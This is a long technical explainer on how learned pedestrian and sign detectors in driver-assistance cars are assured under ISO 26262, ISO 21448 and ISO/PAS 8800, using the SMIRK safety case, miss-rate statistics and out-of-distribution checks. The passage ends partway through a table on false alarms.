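Tests on the right side of the V check the software against specifications on the left. Salay and colleagues point out that ISO 26262 assumes a complete specification of each component's behaviour. Engineers can nearly write one for the software that controls brake pressure, but not for a component that recognises pedestrians. A rule that pedestrians stand upright on two legs leaves out wheelchair users and crouching children, and a rule broad enough to include them will also include some dogs and litter bins.

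Partial specifications can still help. Salay and colleagues suggest that engineers could discard some false detections by specifying that a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall. But the detector learns most of what distinguishes a pedestrian from labelled images. These images take the place of a full specification, and no collection of them is complete. The tests then measure how often the network's output matches the labels people gave the test images.

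Code coverage, the share of a program that the tests have run, also loses most of its value for a neural network. In ordinary software, an untested branch may hide a bug, so engineers write tests until they have run every branch. The retrained toy detector from earlier shows why this isn't enough for a network. One image of the pedestrian at night and one of an empty road run every line of its program and both outcomes of its comparison with the threshold. Coverage is then 100%, but the detector still misses the daytime cyclist. A real network is much larger, but it also performs nearly the same calculation on every image. The tests need to cover the variety of things a camera might see.

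Salay and colleagues also reviewed the 75 software techniques in Part 6 of ISO 26262, of which 34 apply to individual units. About 40% of those 34 had no meaning for a trained model, such as the rule against using the same variable name for two things. Others carried over directly, such as testing values at the edge of the permitted range, or injecting faults, which in a network can mean cutting connections or changing weights at random. But most of the highly recommended techniques that carried over belonged to the lower ASILs.

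Salay and colleagues note that retraining can produce a different network even when the data stay the same, which makes it difficult to rely on parts of an earlier safety assessment. End-to-end models make this harder because they may have no separate units to test. Engineers may find parts inside the network that seem to detect lanes or plan paths, but retraining can change those parts arbitrarily. Tesla shipped an end-to-end model to its customers seven years after Salay and colleagues recommended that ISO 26262 not encourage such designs.

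A detector can also miss a pedestrian when no chip has failed and every line of code is correct. Whether that counts as a fault is debatable. Salay and colleagues would look for a fault in the training set or the learning algorithm. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) notes that such shortcomings could be read as systematic faults, but treats them separately because they need different remedies. ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe and addresses departures from it, so it offers little help when the function itself is not good enough.

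### ISO 21448: hazards without faults

ISO 21448 deals with safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). It covers systems that cannot perceive their surroundings correctly, cope badly with changes in weather or sensor input, or make decisions people do not expect. ISO notes that these problems are particularly relevant to machine learning. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a Level 2 driver not paying attention. Both BlueCruise crashes fall within its scope, even though, as Ford said, the NTSB found no equipment failures.

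A shortcoming in the system does harm only when something in the scene exposes it, such as a bridge shadow that a detector mistakes for a vehicle. ISO 21448 calls this a triggering condition. In *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (2023), engineers analyse an emergency brake by starting with its operational design domain and adding one triggering condition at a time, so that they can tell what caused a bad result. The paper presents this method as a first pass. Testing conditions separately will not uncover a failure that needs two of them together, such as low sun and a wet road.

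ISO 21448 analyses hazards without assigning ASILs, so it can lead to a different result from ISO 26262. Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm analyse a hands-off Level 2 feature that works only on motorways. In their example, the car is on a similar road beside the motorway, but its perception software places it on the motorway. It offers hands-off driving, the driver accepts, and the car may then leave its lane and hit something. Under ISO 26262, they rate the hazard S2 for severity, E2 for exposure and C2 for controllability. These sum to 6, which gives QM (quality management) rather than an ASIL, and they add that the driver is responsible for using the feature in the right place. Under ISO 21448, the manufacturer must still assess the remaining risk, because severity and controllability are both above zero. More generally, they complain that engineers often read QM as "not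 safety-relevant" and then leave the learned component out of the safety analysis.

ISO 21448 divides scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them. Most driving scenarios are known and harmless. For known hazardous scenarios, such as a bridge shadow that the test team has found, engineers can improve the sensors, retrain the detector, restrict where the function works or have the system hand control back to the driver. They then test whether the change worked.

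Unknown hazardous scenarios are harder, because engineers can't write a test for a situation nobody has thought of. They look for these scenarios with long road tests, simulation and, after release, reports from customers' cars. Each one they find becomes a known scenario that they can fix. They never learn exactly how many are left, so they estimate the remaining risk statistically. Retraining can also make a known, harmless scenario hazardous without anyone noticing, as it did with the daytime cyclist in the toy example.

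The manufacturer also has to decide how much remaining risk it will accept. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) works through the standard's own example, an emergency brake that may brake without cause:

P(unneeded braking by the system) ≤ P(rear-end collision caused by a human driver)

If human drivers cause one rear-end collision per million miles (an assumed figure), the system may brake without cause at most once per million miles. The paper calls this limit conservative because not every unneeded braking causes a crash. If one in ten does, the system would add at most one collision per 10 million miles, a tenth of the human rate. But the inequality alone does not require the emergency brake to prevent enough crashes to offset those it adds.

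Another principle, "positive risk balance", requires the benefit to outweigh any new risk. The system described earlier, which prevented 100 deaths among people in cars and caused 20 among pedestrians, would meet that requirement. It might fail under "as low as reasonably practicable" if the manufacturer could fix the cause of the 20 deaths at reasonable cost. Abbaspour and colleagues list both principles, among others, and the choice between them can determine whether the car goes on sale.

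### ISO/PAS 8800: adapting both standards to machine learning

In December 2024, ISO published *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, better known as ISO/PAS 8800. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", can be issued sooner than a full ISO standard. ISO/PAS 8800 tailors ISO 26262 for malfunctions in AI systems and extends ISO 21448 for their shortcomings. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), the first step in using it is to decide which parts of a product stay under ISO 26262. The trained model and the AI system around it fall under ISO/PAS 8800.

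One of its central terms is "output insufficiency", which broadly means an output that is not good enough for safety in the situation, even if no component has failed. A detector has an output insufficiency if it draws no box around a visible pedestrian, or draws the box around the pedestrian's shadow instead.

The document sets out an AI safety lifecycle, which *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) describes as an extension of the V-model in ISO 26262. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, engineers start an assurance argument and derive safety requirements for the AI system. They then collect data, develop the model, test it alone and inside the larger system, and monitor it after release. They repeat these steps as they find problems.

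Abbaspour and colleagues show how to turn a general requirement into specific ones, using the example of a component that judges whether a car is on a suitable road. They start by requiring the car to use several kinds of sensor to confirm where it is. To make the component robust, they require that its accuracy fall by less than one percentage point when the satellite position is off by five metres or the camera image is blurred. To address the hazard of leaving the permitted road unnoticed, they require the system to alert the driver and start slowing the car within 100 milliseconds if the component's confidence drops below 0.80.

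ISO/PAS 8800 treats data much as it treats code. Each dataset has its own lifecycle, in which engineers write requirements for it, design and build it, analyse it for gaps, check it and maintain it. They must also be able to trace the model's safety requirements to matching data requirements, and the reverse. If a detector misses wheelchair users, engineers can use these links to find out whether the data requirements left them out or whether the people collecting images found too few examples to meet the requirements.

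The assurance argument serves as a safety case for the AI system. For a pedestrian detector, the claim might be that it misses people rarely enough on lit urban roads, supported by the data analysis, the test results and an account of what the rest of the car does when the detector fails. The manufacturer collects data from cars in use and periodically re-evaluates the argument. A modified model needs new approval before release.

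Two other documents come up often but address automated driving (Levels 3 to 5). UL 4600, an American standard, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product should contain. ISO/TS 5083 covers the design, verification and validation of automated driving systems, and one of its annexes applies ISO/PAS 8800 to them. An ISO draft includes an example of validation by calculating collision rates. A manufacturer of a Level 2 system can borrow methods from both documents, but neither specifies how much the manufacturer may rely on the driver.

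### Guidance on process, but no pass mark

An engineer could follow all of these documents and still not know how many pedestrians a detector may miss. The introduction to ISO/PAS 8800 says "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements" for reaching an acceptably low risk, because uses of AI vary so widely and the technology changes so fast. Each project therefore has to make its own argument that its risk is acceptably low.

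ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that someone has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole car into error rates for the model. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) argues that the older standards do not provide a way to do this for Level 3 systems. Part of the difficulty applies to Level 2, where the calculation also needs a figure for how often drivers catch errors, and nobody has a good one.

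The usual reply is that a single pass mark would be a poor measure of safety. A detector that misses one image in a hundred may be safe if the misses are scattered, because the tracker can fill the gaps, but deadly if they are all images of the same pedestrian. How dangerous a miss is also depends on the car's speed, its other sensors and what the driver is doing. A universal pass mark of 99% would also tempt manufacturers to choose test images on which their detectors reach it.

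An example from Abbaspour and colleagues shows how such numbers can mislead. They require the road-type component to be right at least 99% of the time and to make no more than one false classification in ten hours of operation. The second limit is far stricter. If the component classifies the road five times a second, the rate at which they want it to compute its confidence, it makes 180,000 classifications in ten hours, and at 99% accuracy 1,800 of them could be wrong. A team that tested only the first limit could pass a component that badly fails the second.

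They also give a sample risk target of at most one undesired event per million kilometres. The assumed fleet of 3 million cars drives about 48 billion kilometres a year, so it could meet that target and still have 48,000 such events annually. They offer these figures as a proof of concept, and each manufacturer has to choose its own. Two manufacturers could therefore follow the same process carefully and release detectors with very different error rates.

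So the reply is a good answer to anyone who wants one number for every model, but not to the complaint that manufacturers set their own targets. An outside assessor can check that the target follows from a stated level of acceptable risk and that the tests support the target. But the assessor needs a standard from outside the company to judge whether that level of risk is acceptable.

Process guidance also works only if the documentation is updated when the model changes. Saeeda and Abraham (2026), in *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers who work on automotive perception. They describe written requirements that no longer match what the retrained system does, and checks that teams postpone because new software arrives faster than they can validate it. Sixteen interviews, drawn largely from the Swedish car industry,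 cannot show how common these problems are. They are serious where they occur, because the assurance argument then describes an earlier model.

### Revisions under way in 2026

ISO is revising all three documents. A third edition of ISO 26262 is at the working-draft stage, and the comment period on one draft of the vocabulary closed on 3 March 2026, according to the Albanian standards body's catalogue (DPS's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1*). In a 2024 blog post, *What to expect with version 3 of ISO 26262*, the safety company UL predicted publication in 2027 and said that the new edition would adapt the software requirements of Part 6 to machine learning. But the split with ISO 21448 seems likely to remain, because the draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 7* still excludes "nominal performance", meaning how well a system does its job when nothing is broken.

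Work on a second edition of ISO 21448 began on 14 October 2025, according to *Road vehicles*, a project listing from the German standards institute DIN. ISO lists ISO/PAS 8800 as due for revision too, though it is less than two years old.

DIN's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* records that work on an ISO technical report of that name, the project closest to addressing the missing pass mark, started on 2 June 2026. Technical reports are informative rather than binding, so this one may give manufacturers and assessors common ways to measure a model but still leave them to decide what score is acceptable.

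## How is one version of a learned detector shown to be safe enough?

The standards set no pass mark, so each team has to argue that its own detector is good enough, and outsiders can rarely read the full argument. SMIRK, the pedestrian emergency brake whose hazard ratings were discussed earlier, is an exception. Markus Borg and colleagues published its code, data and complete safety case in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. SMIRK is a research demonstrator that runs only in a simulator, and its designers stress that nobody should ever use it in a real vehicle.

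The SMIRK team followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York for building a safety case around a learned component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) splits the work into six stages. Engineers first work out how the component could contribute to a hazard, then write requirements for the model, prepare data, and train, verify and deploy the model. Each stage ends with an argument and the evidence for it. SMIRK's safety case has 34 items of evidence and covers a single function on an empty country road.

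### From a hazard to a number

SMIRK's operational design domain is deliberately narrow. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line. A radar finds objects ahead, and software estimates the time to collision. When the estimate falls below four seconds, a neural network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. A second network, the anomaly check, rejects objects that look unlike the training images. If the object passes this check and some common-sense rules, such as that a pedestrian cannot be in midair, SMIRK brakes at full power.

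Because missing a pedestrian is a hazard, the detector must recognise pedestrians whenever the time to collision is under four seconds. At 70 km/h the car covers about 78 metres in that time, which is within the 80-metre range set in the more detailed requirements. A car braking at 5 metres per second squared needs about 38 metres to stop from that speed, so the range leaves some room for late detection.

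The team then required the detector to find 93% of pedestrians within 80 metres and miss no more than 7% within 50 metres. It took the 93% from an example in the AMLAS guidance and then checked it in its own trials. Nobody derived the figure from an acceptable number of injuries. Hawkins and colleagues expect a project to have set an acceptable level of risk before it starts on the model, but SMIRK's top requirement, to brake if and only if it is about to hit a pedestrian, contains no rate to work from.

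### Data, training and results

The team generated its images in the simulator, using the eight human figures in its catalogue: six adults in casual or business clothes, a child and a construction worker. The team ran each figure through 616 scripted scenarios with different speeds, angles and distances. Five geometric shapes, such as cones and cubes, represented everything that is not a pedestrian. The data specification's requirements included distances from 10 to 100 metres and labelled boxes no more than 10% larger than the person.

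Three of the adults appeared in the development data and two more in the developers' internal tests. The team kept the child, the construction worker and the remaining adult in business clothes, a woman, for the final verification. Splitting the data by figure prevents a detector from scoring well just because the same figure appeared in earlier data. Engineers from a company that had not worked on the model ran the verification on 208,884 images.

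| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% as first written, 3% in the results | 0.13% | 2.3% |

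The detector alone exceeded the limit on false detections. The developers had set its score threshold to give a false detection rate of exactly 0.1% on their validation images, and the rate doubled on new images. The anomaly check solved this by rejecting every geometric shape. But it also rejected real pedestrians, which raised the number of images with a missed pedestrian within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927.

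The last row is awkward for the safety case because the complete system fails the written requirement, which is that 99% of five-image runs contain no more than one miss. At most 1% of runs may therefore contain more, but the limit used in the results is 3%. The complete system passes under that limit, with more than one miss in 2.3% of runs.

### Why frame accuracy is not braking safety

Most of these figures count single images, but a car seldom crashes because of an error on one image. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) worked out how many misses it takes to cause a crash when a car approaches a stopped vehicle at up to 40 km/h. The car's tracker drops the stopped vehicle after nine misses in a row, and the car then stops braking. In the worst case, a further half-second without braking, or five frames at ten frames a second, makes a crash unavoidable. A crash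 therefore requires at least 14 misses in an approach of up to 55 frames.

If misses are independent, a detector that misses a pedestrian in 7% of frames would miss ten in a row with a probability of 0.07¹⁰, or about 3 in a trillion. But very different patterns of misses can produce the same 7% rate (the second and third rows use assumed patterns).

| How a 7% miss rate arises | Chance of missing ten frames in a row |
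|---|---|
| Each miss is independent of the last | 3 in a trillion |
| After a miss, the detector misses the next frame 80% of the time | About 1 in 100 |
| The detector misses 7% of people in every frame and nobody else in any | 7 in 100 |

All three detectors are right in 93% of frames. SMIRK processes ten images a second, so ten misses in a row last one second, during which a car at 70 km/h travels 19 metres.

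Real detectors are unlikely to resemble the first row. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) attributes most of a detector's chance of success to features of the object and its surroundings that last from one frame to the next. In one example, the detector fails on a black car, probably because the car is far away and black surfaces absorb a lidar sensor's laser pulses. The car's color stays the same between frames, and a pedestrian's pose, clothing and lighting change slowly compared with the frame rate.

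Misses also cluster in SMIRK's results. Within 80 metres, the detector alone missed pedestrians in about 0.14% of the images that contained one. If those misses were independent, a set of five images would contain two or more of them about 0.002% of the time. The team observed this 0.13% of the time, nearly 70 times as often.

The length of gaps in detection can matter more than the overall detection rate. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulated a car following another vehicle, varying how often the car detected that vehicle and how long the gaps lasted. Gap length had a much larger effect than detection rate on whether the car avoided a collision. Even with a low detection rate, the car could avoid a collision if the gaps were short enough.

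A long gap in detection is not always dangerous, though. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an object that a detector missed for about 16 seconds. Throughout the gap, the braking needed to avoid a collision stayed between 0.2 and 1.6 metres per second squared, which is gentle. The paper proposes rating each miss by the braking it would require, and each persistent false detection by the speed the car would lose unnecessarily. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses a simpler filter, counting a missed car as hazardous only if it is in a defined region of interest.

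Frame scores can also make a detector look worse than it is. SMIRK's tests count a detection as correct only if the overlap between the predicted and true boxes is at least half the total area they cover. A box drawn too small around a distant child therefore counts as a false detection, even though braking for that child would be right.

### What a test set can support in a rare group

The SMIRK team broke its results down by the pedestrian's distance, walking speed, sex and age, and by whether the pedestrian was partly out of view. The table gives the share of pedestrian images, at all distances, in which the system missed the person.

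| Group | Pedestrian images | Detector alone | With anomaly check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 202,712 | 2.1% | 3.5% |
| Female | 67,569 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Male | 67,609 | 0.1% | 3.8% |
| Children | 67,534 | 6.1% | 6.4% |
| At the edge of the image | 1,031 | 16.0% | 21.9% |

More than nine in ten of the misses involving children were beyond 80 metres, outside the required range, where a child fills only a few pixels. Within 80 metres, the complete system missed the child in about 0.6% of images.

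The male row is more serious. The only man in the verification data was the construction worker, and he accounts for 2,546 of the 2,762 misses that the anomaly check added within 50 metres. The human figures in the training data wore casual or business clothes, so his work clothes may be the reason. An engineer who read only the label "male" could look for a bias against men instead. Road workers are also more likely than most people to be standing in the road when a real car approaches. SMIRK never rechecks an object that the anomaly check has rejected, so one wrong rejection can prevent braking for a whole encounter.

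All the images of children show the same boy. The detector's success with him is good evidence that it can detect him in different poses and at different distances, but very weak evidence that it can detect other children. If a detector that misses a person in one image tends to miss them in others, the number of different people in the test matters more than the number of images.

Suppose a test set contains 60 different wheelchair users and the detector finds all of them. The highest miss rate p that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

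(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If a detector is tested on 60 wheelchair users and misses none, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is about 4.9%, so it could still be missing one wheelchair user in 20. If each person appears in 50 images and an engineer counts all 3,000 images as different people, the calculated limit falls to 0.1%, but the test still covers only 60 people. Supporting a miss rate of 1% would take 299 people and no misses.

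A small group can dominate the risk estimate for the whole system. Salay and colleagues separated crowded scenes from ordinary ones and tested how often their detector missed the vehicle ahead. They used the upper end of a 99% confidence interval for the miss rate, p, and calculated the chance of at least 14 misses in 55 frames:

P = Σ C(55, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ᵏ, for k from 14 to 55

| Scenes | Frames tested | Missed | Upper bound for p | Chance of 14 or more misses |
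|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,479 | 5.2% | 6.7% | 0.001% |
| Crowded | 67 | 4.5% | 11.0% | 0.2% |

The detector did slightly better in crowded scenes, but the upper bound there is much higher because there are only 67 frames. Crowded scenes make up at most 4.3% of the total but contribute 89% of the estimated risk. Collecting more crowded frames might lower the estimate a great deal without any change to the detector.

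Even 11% is probably too low, because it comes from an approximation that works badly with only three misses (4.5% of 67). An exact calculation gives an upper bound of about 15% and raises the last figure in the table from 0.2% to about 3.6%. The formula also assumes that misses are independent. Salay and colleagues accept this assumption for typical cars but not for unusual ones, where a detector that misses once will probably keep missing.

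Some groups of cases are small even in simulation, where it is easy to add more. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) tests a last-resort emergency brake. In simulations where a vehicle ahead braked, the system failed to respond in only 75 of 140,292 avoidable conflicts. The same set included just 18 cases in which the system should not have braked, and it braked in four of them (22%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 48%). A second set, with traffic crossing the car's path, included 71,497 cases in which the system should not have braked. It braked in 1.1% of those, but it missed 24% of the avoidable collisions in that set.

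### When simulation counts as evidence

After testing the detector on images, the SMIRK team ran the whole system in the simulator. Combining the pedestrian's position, speed, direction and appearance with the car's speed gave 2,430 possible scenarios. The team chose 25 of them, aiming to include every pair of settings at least once. SMIRK began braking at the first possible moment in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23.

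In one of the other two, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second. SMIRK's detection was perfect, but the car still hit the pedestrian at 15.99 metres per second. The run meets the test's criterion because SMIRK only has to start braking. A test that recorded only detections would not have shown how little the detection changed the outcome.

The strength of simulator tests as evidence depends on the safety claim. SMIRK's safety case covers a system that operates in a simulator, so tests in that simulator are direct evidence. A manufacturer making a claim about a road car would also have to show that the simulator reproduces everything that affects the result. Hawkins and colleagues ask developers to record how they configured a simulator, so that others can repeat the tests and check the configuration against the intended conditions. They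 add that the simulator might need its own approval, as some software tools do in aviation.

SMIRK's simulator is weakest as a test for ghost braking. The system never braked for a geometric shape, either in 13 scripted scenarios or in versions with randomly varied settings. But the simulated world contains only what the team put there, so it has no dogs, litter bins or bridge shadows to confuse the detector. The radar is also simplified, with one signature for all pedestrians and another for all shapes. The team also reports from earlier work that very similar scenarios can give considerably different results in different simulators.

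Engineers can check a simulated braking distance against a few runs on a test track. It is much harder to check that a detector makes errors as often on simulated images as on real ones, because that requires a large set of real images from the same conditions. A pass in simulation is evidence of safety only to the extent that the simulator matches the road, but a failure is useful even before engineers have checked the match, because it gives the test team a specific case to try on the track.

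### The finished argument

SMIRK's final argument is a tree of claims. The top claim is that the pedestrian-recognition component meets its safety requirements in the defined conditions. The claims under it, each with evidence, are that the requirements are valid, the data is sufficient, the training is appropriate, the verification is independent and the finished system is sound. The team recorded one assumption, that the earlier hazard analysis had given the component the right requirements.

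The argument also relies on the driver. When the anomaly check rejects an object, SMIRK does not brake, which is acceptable under the safety case because the driver remains in control. The driver is therefore the main safeguard for the construction worker.

The team concludes that it has enough evidence that the learned component is safe in its operational design domain. The evidence supports that conclusion for one frozen model and a handful of simulated people, provided the reader accepts the 3% limit on bad runs of images. Readers can find that weak point only because the team published everything rather than just stating that the detector had passed.

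### A stop-sign detector under ISO/PAS 8800

BSI has published a worked example by Hawkins (2025), who also led the work on AMLAS. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* follows a stop-sign detector for an automated vehicle. It starts from a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles, but does not give the number. Engineers combine this with how often the car meets a stop sign, how many frames the software needs and how far the car takes to stop. From these they derive a requirement to detect stop signs in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres.

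This is a better starting point than SMIRK's borrowed 93%, but if engineers calculate the 95% over the whole test set, a detector can pass even if it misses one sign in 20 in every frame where that sign appears. SMIRK's limit on misses within five images at least addresses clustered misses.

Hawkins then combines the requirements for missed signs, false detections and position into a single requirement, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. Average precision summarises how well a detector finds real objects without reporting false ones, across all possible score thresholds. A car uses only one threshold, so a detector with a good average can still miss too many signs at that threshold. Hawkins acknowledges that engineers must justify how the single score reflects the three requirements, and has them weigh missed signs against false detections when they choose between candidate models.

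The developers also had to adapt the data. The roughly 52,000 images came from Germany, but the vehicle is meant for British roads, so they removed irrelevant signs. They had too few images of heavy rain and added synthetic images, using generative AI for rain and glare and simple mathematical models for fog. In verification, the chosen model's score stayed above 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5 on the test's scale. To use that result, someone still has to convert 0.5 into metres of visibility and show that artificial haze affects the detector as real fog does.

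The example ends once the component is verified. It does not test the detector in a vehicle or count missed stop signs per 1,000 miles, so it never checks the detector against the number it started from. SMIRK does test the whole system, but it does not base those tests on an acceptable accident rate.

### What goes wrong when companies specify perception

In both examples, the requirements stay fixed while engineers test the model. In the industry interviews mentioned earlier, Saeeda and Abraham describe how written requirements fall behind a changing system, a problem they call requirements debt.

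New sensors are one cause, because a camera with a different resolution or field of view changes what the detector receives, and engineers have to recalibrate the software that combines it with radar or lidar. If they update the camera's specification but not the requirements that depend on it, later tests may check the wrong thing. New functions cause a similar problem. A team that adds pedestrian movement prediction also needs to specify how far ahead and how accurately the system must predict. If such expectations stay unwritten, as Saeeda and Abraham report can happen, testers have nothing to check the predictions against.

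The interviewees also differ on what a good result is. One solution architect calculates accuracy in every scenario and says "you take the worst scenario". A machine-learning engineer would accept a worse result in one place for a more important improvement elsewhere. A team following the architect's approach would judge SMIRK by its result for the construction worker, while a team following the engineer's could weigh that result against the false braking that the anomaly check prevents. A requirement that gives only an overall rate does not specify which approach to use.

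The quotations support some of these findings better than others. Several interviewees describe rapid change but don't mention anyone skipping a check, so the conclusion that checks were skipped is partly the researchers' interpretation. It is plausible, since even the small SMIRK project ended up with two versions of one limit.

### When there is no detector output to test

If an end-to-end model outputs only a path, engineers cannot calculate how many pedestrians it misses within 50 metres or how often it misses the same pedestrian in two of five images. Most of SMIRK's numerical requirements would not apply to such a model, and neither would the breakdown of results that exposed the problem with the construction worker.

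The tests of the whole system would still work. Engineers can record when the car begins to brake, how close it comes to the pedestrian, and its speed at any impact. They can also run the same scene with and without the pedestrian and check whether the planned speed changes. These measurements reflect safety more directly than frame accuracy does, and they automatically include the effect of persistent misses.

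Scenario tests take far more work per result than image tests. SMIRK's verification used 208,884 images but only 25 scripted scenarios with pedestrians, and each scenario gives one outcome. To support a failure rate below 1% for wheelchair users alone, engineers would need 299 varied encounters without a failure. They would have to simulate most of these, because they couldn't safely stage them all with real people. The simulator would then have to produce realistic images and realistic vehicle behaviour together, since the model turns images directly into vehicle behaviour.

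Without a detector output, the reasoning is also harder to divide into parts, because there are no missed frames to count. Salay and colleagues used a count of 14 missed frames to join the results of separate studies of the detector and the car's braking.

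## How does a system know it has left the conditions it was designed for?

SMIRK's safety case covers a rural road in clear daylight with at most one pedestrian. The team tested only in clear conditions, so its results would not apply in fog. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), a review from the University of York, points out that engineers make every safety claim for a defined operational design domain (ODD) and cannot assume that the claim holds outside it. A person or some part of the car therefore has to notice when the car leaves the ODD.

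### Writing the limits down

An operational design domain (ODD) is usually a list of conditions with a limit on each. This example is for an imaginary Level 2 motorway system, and all its limits are assumed.

| Condition | Limit | How the car could check | How the check could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road type | Motorways only | Map and satellite position | The car is on a parallel road |
| Speed | Up to 130 km/h | Wheel-speed sensors | Rarely fails |
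| Roadworks | None | Map, or cameras | The roadworks are newer than the map |
| Low sun | No glare that hides vehicles within 150 m | Clock and compass for the sun's position, cameras for its effect | The glare comes from a wet road or a lorry |
| Fog, dust | Visibility of at least 150 m | Cameras | The software overestimates how far it can see |

UNECE's regulation for Level 2 systems defines system boundaries as "verifiable or measurable" limits that the manufacturer sets. "Visibility of at least 150 metres" is measurable, while "good weather" would be hard to verify. But a camera does not measure visibility directly, so software has to estimate it from clues such as contrast. The regulation's definition of detection range also accounts for sensors deteriorating over the car's life. A minimum visibility that suits a new car may be too low for a ten-year-old one with a scratched windscreen.

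Checks that use a map, a clock or a speedometer can fail, as in the Qualcomm engineers' example of a car that wrongly places itself on the motorway, but fog does not make them fail more often. Detecting fog with a camera is harder, because the fog that hides the car ahead also degrades the camera's images.

### Should the car block the system, or may the driver decide?

Under UNECE's regulation, which applies in Europe, a Level 2 system stops assisting when its software determines that the car is outside the system boundaries. The regulation's introduction acknowledges that a system may fail to recognise some environmental conditions, and it also relies on the driver to be in control throughout.

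In 2017, after a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a lorry crossing a Florida highway, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) recommended that manufacturers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla disagreed, arguing that the driver of a Level 2 car decides where the system is suitable to use.

Tesla's view has some merit. The driver is responsible anyway and can see when there is fog. A system that works less well in mist may still be better than none, since it can hold the lane while the driver looks for tail lights. Blocking the system can also be dangerous if the car stops steering at 110 km/h just as the driver loses sight of the road.

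A driver can see fog but not how it affects the camera. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla about crashes in poor visibility, suggests that the drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired the system or that it was up to them to intervene. The letter also lists 15 public statements for Tesla to justify, including "FSD [Full Self-Driving] Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions". Drivers cannot be expected to set sensible limits on when they use the system if the manufacturer tells them that hardly any are needed.

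Leaving the decision to drivers also assumes that they are fit to make it. Topka (2025), who directs NHTSA's defects office, wrote to Tesla about a function that NHTSA feared would encourage drowsy drivers to use FSD, although Tesla's own manuals require drivers to be attentive.

There is a strong case for blocking the system outside limits that a map can check, since a wrong refusal only inconveniences the driver. Fog is harder to handle. A car can reasonably refuse to start assisting in fog, but if it runs into fog at speed, it does better to warn the driver and slow down while it continues to steer. The software must recognise the fog to do either. NHTSA asked Tesla which conditions FSD recognises and drives through, which make it hand over to the driver, and which it cannot recognise.

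### How software detects degraded conditions

A sensor-degradation check looks for signs that the camera's view is impaired. Large areas of pure white suggest glare, low contrast across the whole image suggests fog, and a patch that never changes while the car is moving suggests dirt. Engineers can write rules for these signs or train a classifier to recognise them. Tesla seems to have trained one, judging by NHTSA's request for the training data and decision thresholds of two functions, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", and for the number of examples that show fog, glare or airborne dust. A learned check can miss a kind of fog that was rare in its training data, just as a learned detector can miss a wheelchair user.

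Confidence estimates use the detector's own scores. If the score for the car ahead falls from 0.95 to 0.60 as mist thickens, the software can warn the driver before it stops detecting the car. This works only for objects the detector has found, because a car it misses has no score. Networks can also give high scores to wrong answers, particularly on images unlike those they trained on.

Out-of-distribution detection addresses that last problem by measuring how far an input is from the training data. A common method is to take the list of numbers that the network computes from an image, x, and measure its distance, d, from the lists for the training images. The software raises an alarm if

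d(x) > τ

where τ is a threshold that the engineers choose. SMIRK's anomaly check, which rejected both the geometric shapes and the construction worker, is a detector of this general type.

Fog is an example of covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes but the right label for each input, described by p(y|x), does not. A pedestrian in fog should still be labelled a pedestrian, but the network has seen few such images. Hodge and colleagues list several causes of covariate shift, including faulty sensors that blur the image, more rain or fog than the designers expected, and gaps in the training data where examples would have been too costly or dangerous to collect.

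They use traffic signs to show that "outside the ODD" and "outside what the model has learned" are different things. For a car built for Europe, a Chinese sign is outside the ODD. A rare European sign is inside the ODD, but the model may not have learned it because few training images contain it. The model may also fail to learn a sign that was in the data because of how the engineers set up the training. A check that compares images with the training data has a fair chance of flagging the first two signs. It will probably pass the third, which the model gets wrong, because that sign resembles the training images.

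In a safety case, such a check can therefore support the claim that the car is still in conditions like those in which engineers tested it, but not the claim that the detector is right in those conditions. Hodge and colleagues also want the system to log violations in service, because a violation can invalidate the safety case. They also want a plan for what happens after an alarm, from the car's immediate response to the eventual fix. A manufacturer that relies on the check then needs evidence of how often it misses bad conditions, how often it gives false alarms and how long it takes.

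### Missed warnings and false alarms

Dangerous visibility is rare, so even a good check for it can give mostly false alarms. Suppose visibility is dangerously poor for 200 out of every 100,000 minutes of driving, and engineers can choose between two thresholds for the check.

| | Sensitive threshold | Less sensitive threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Share of bad minutes that the check catches | 95% | 70% |
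| Share of good minutes with a false alarm | 1% | 0.1% |
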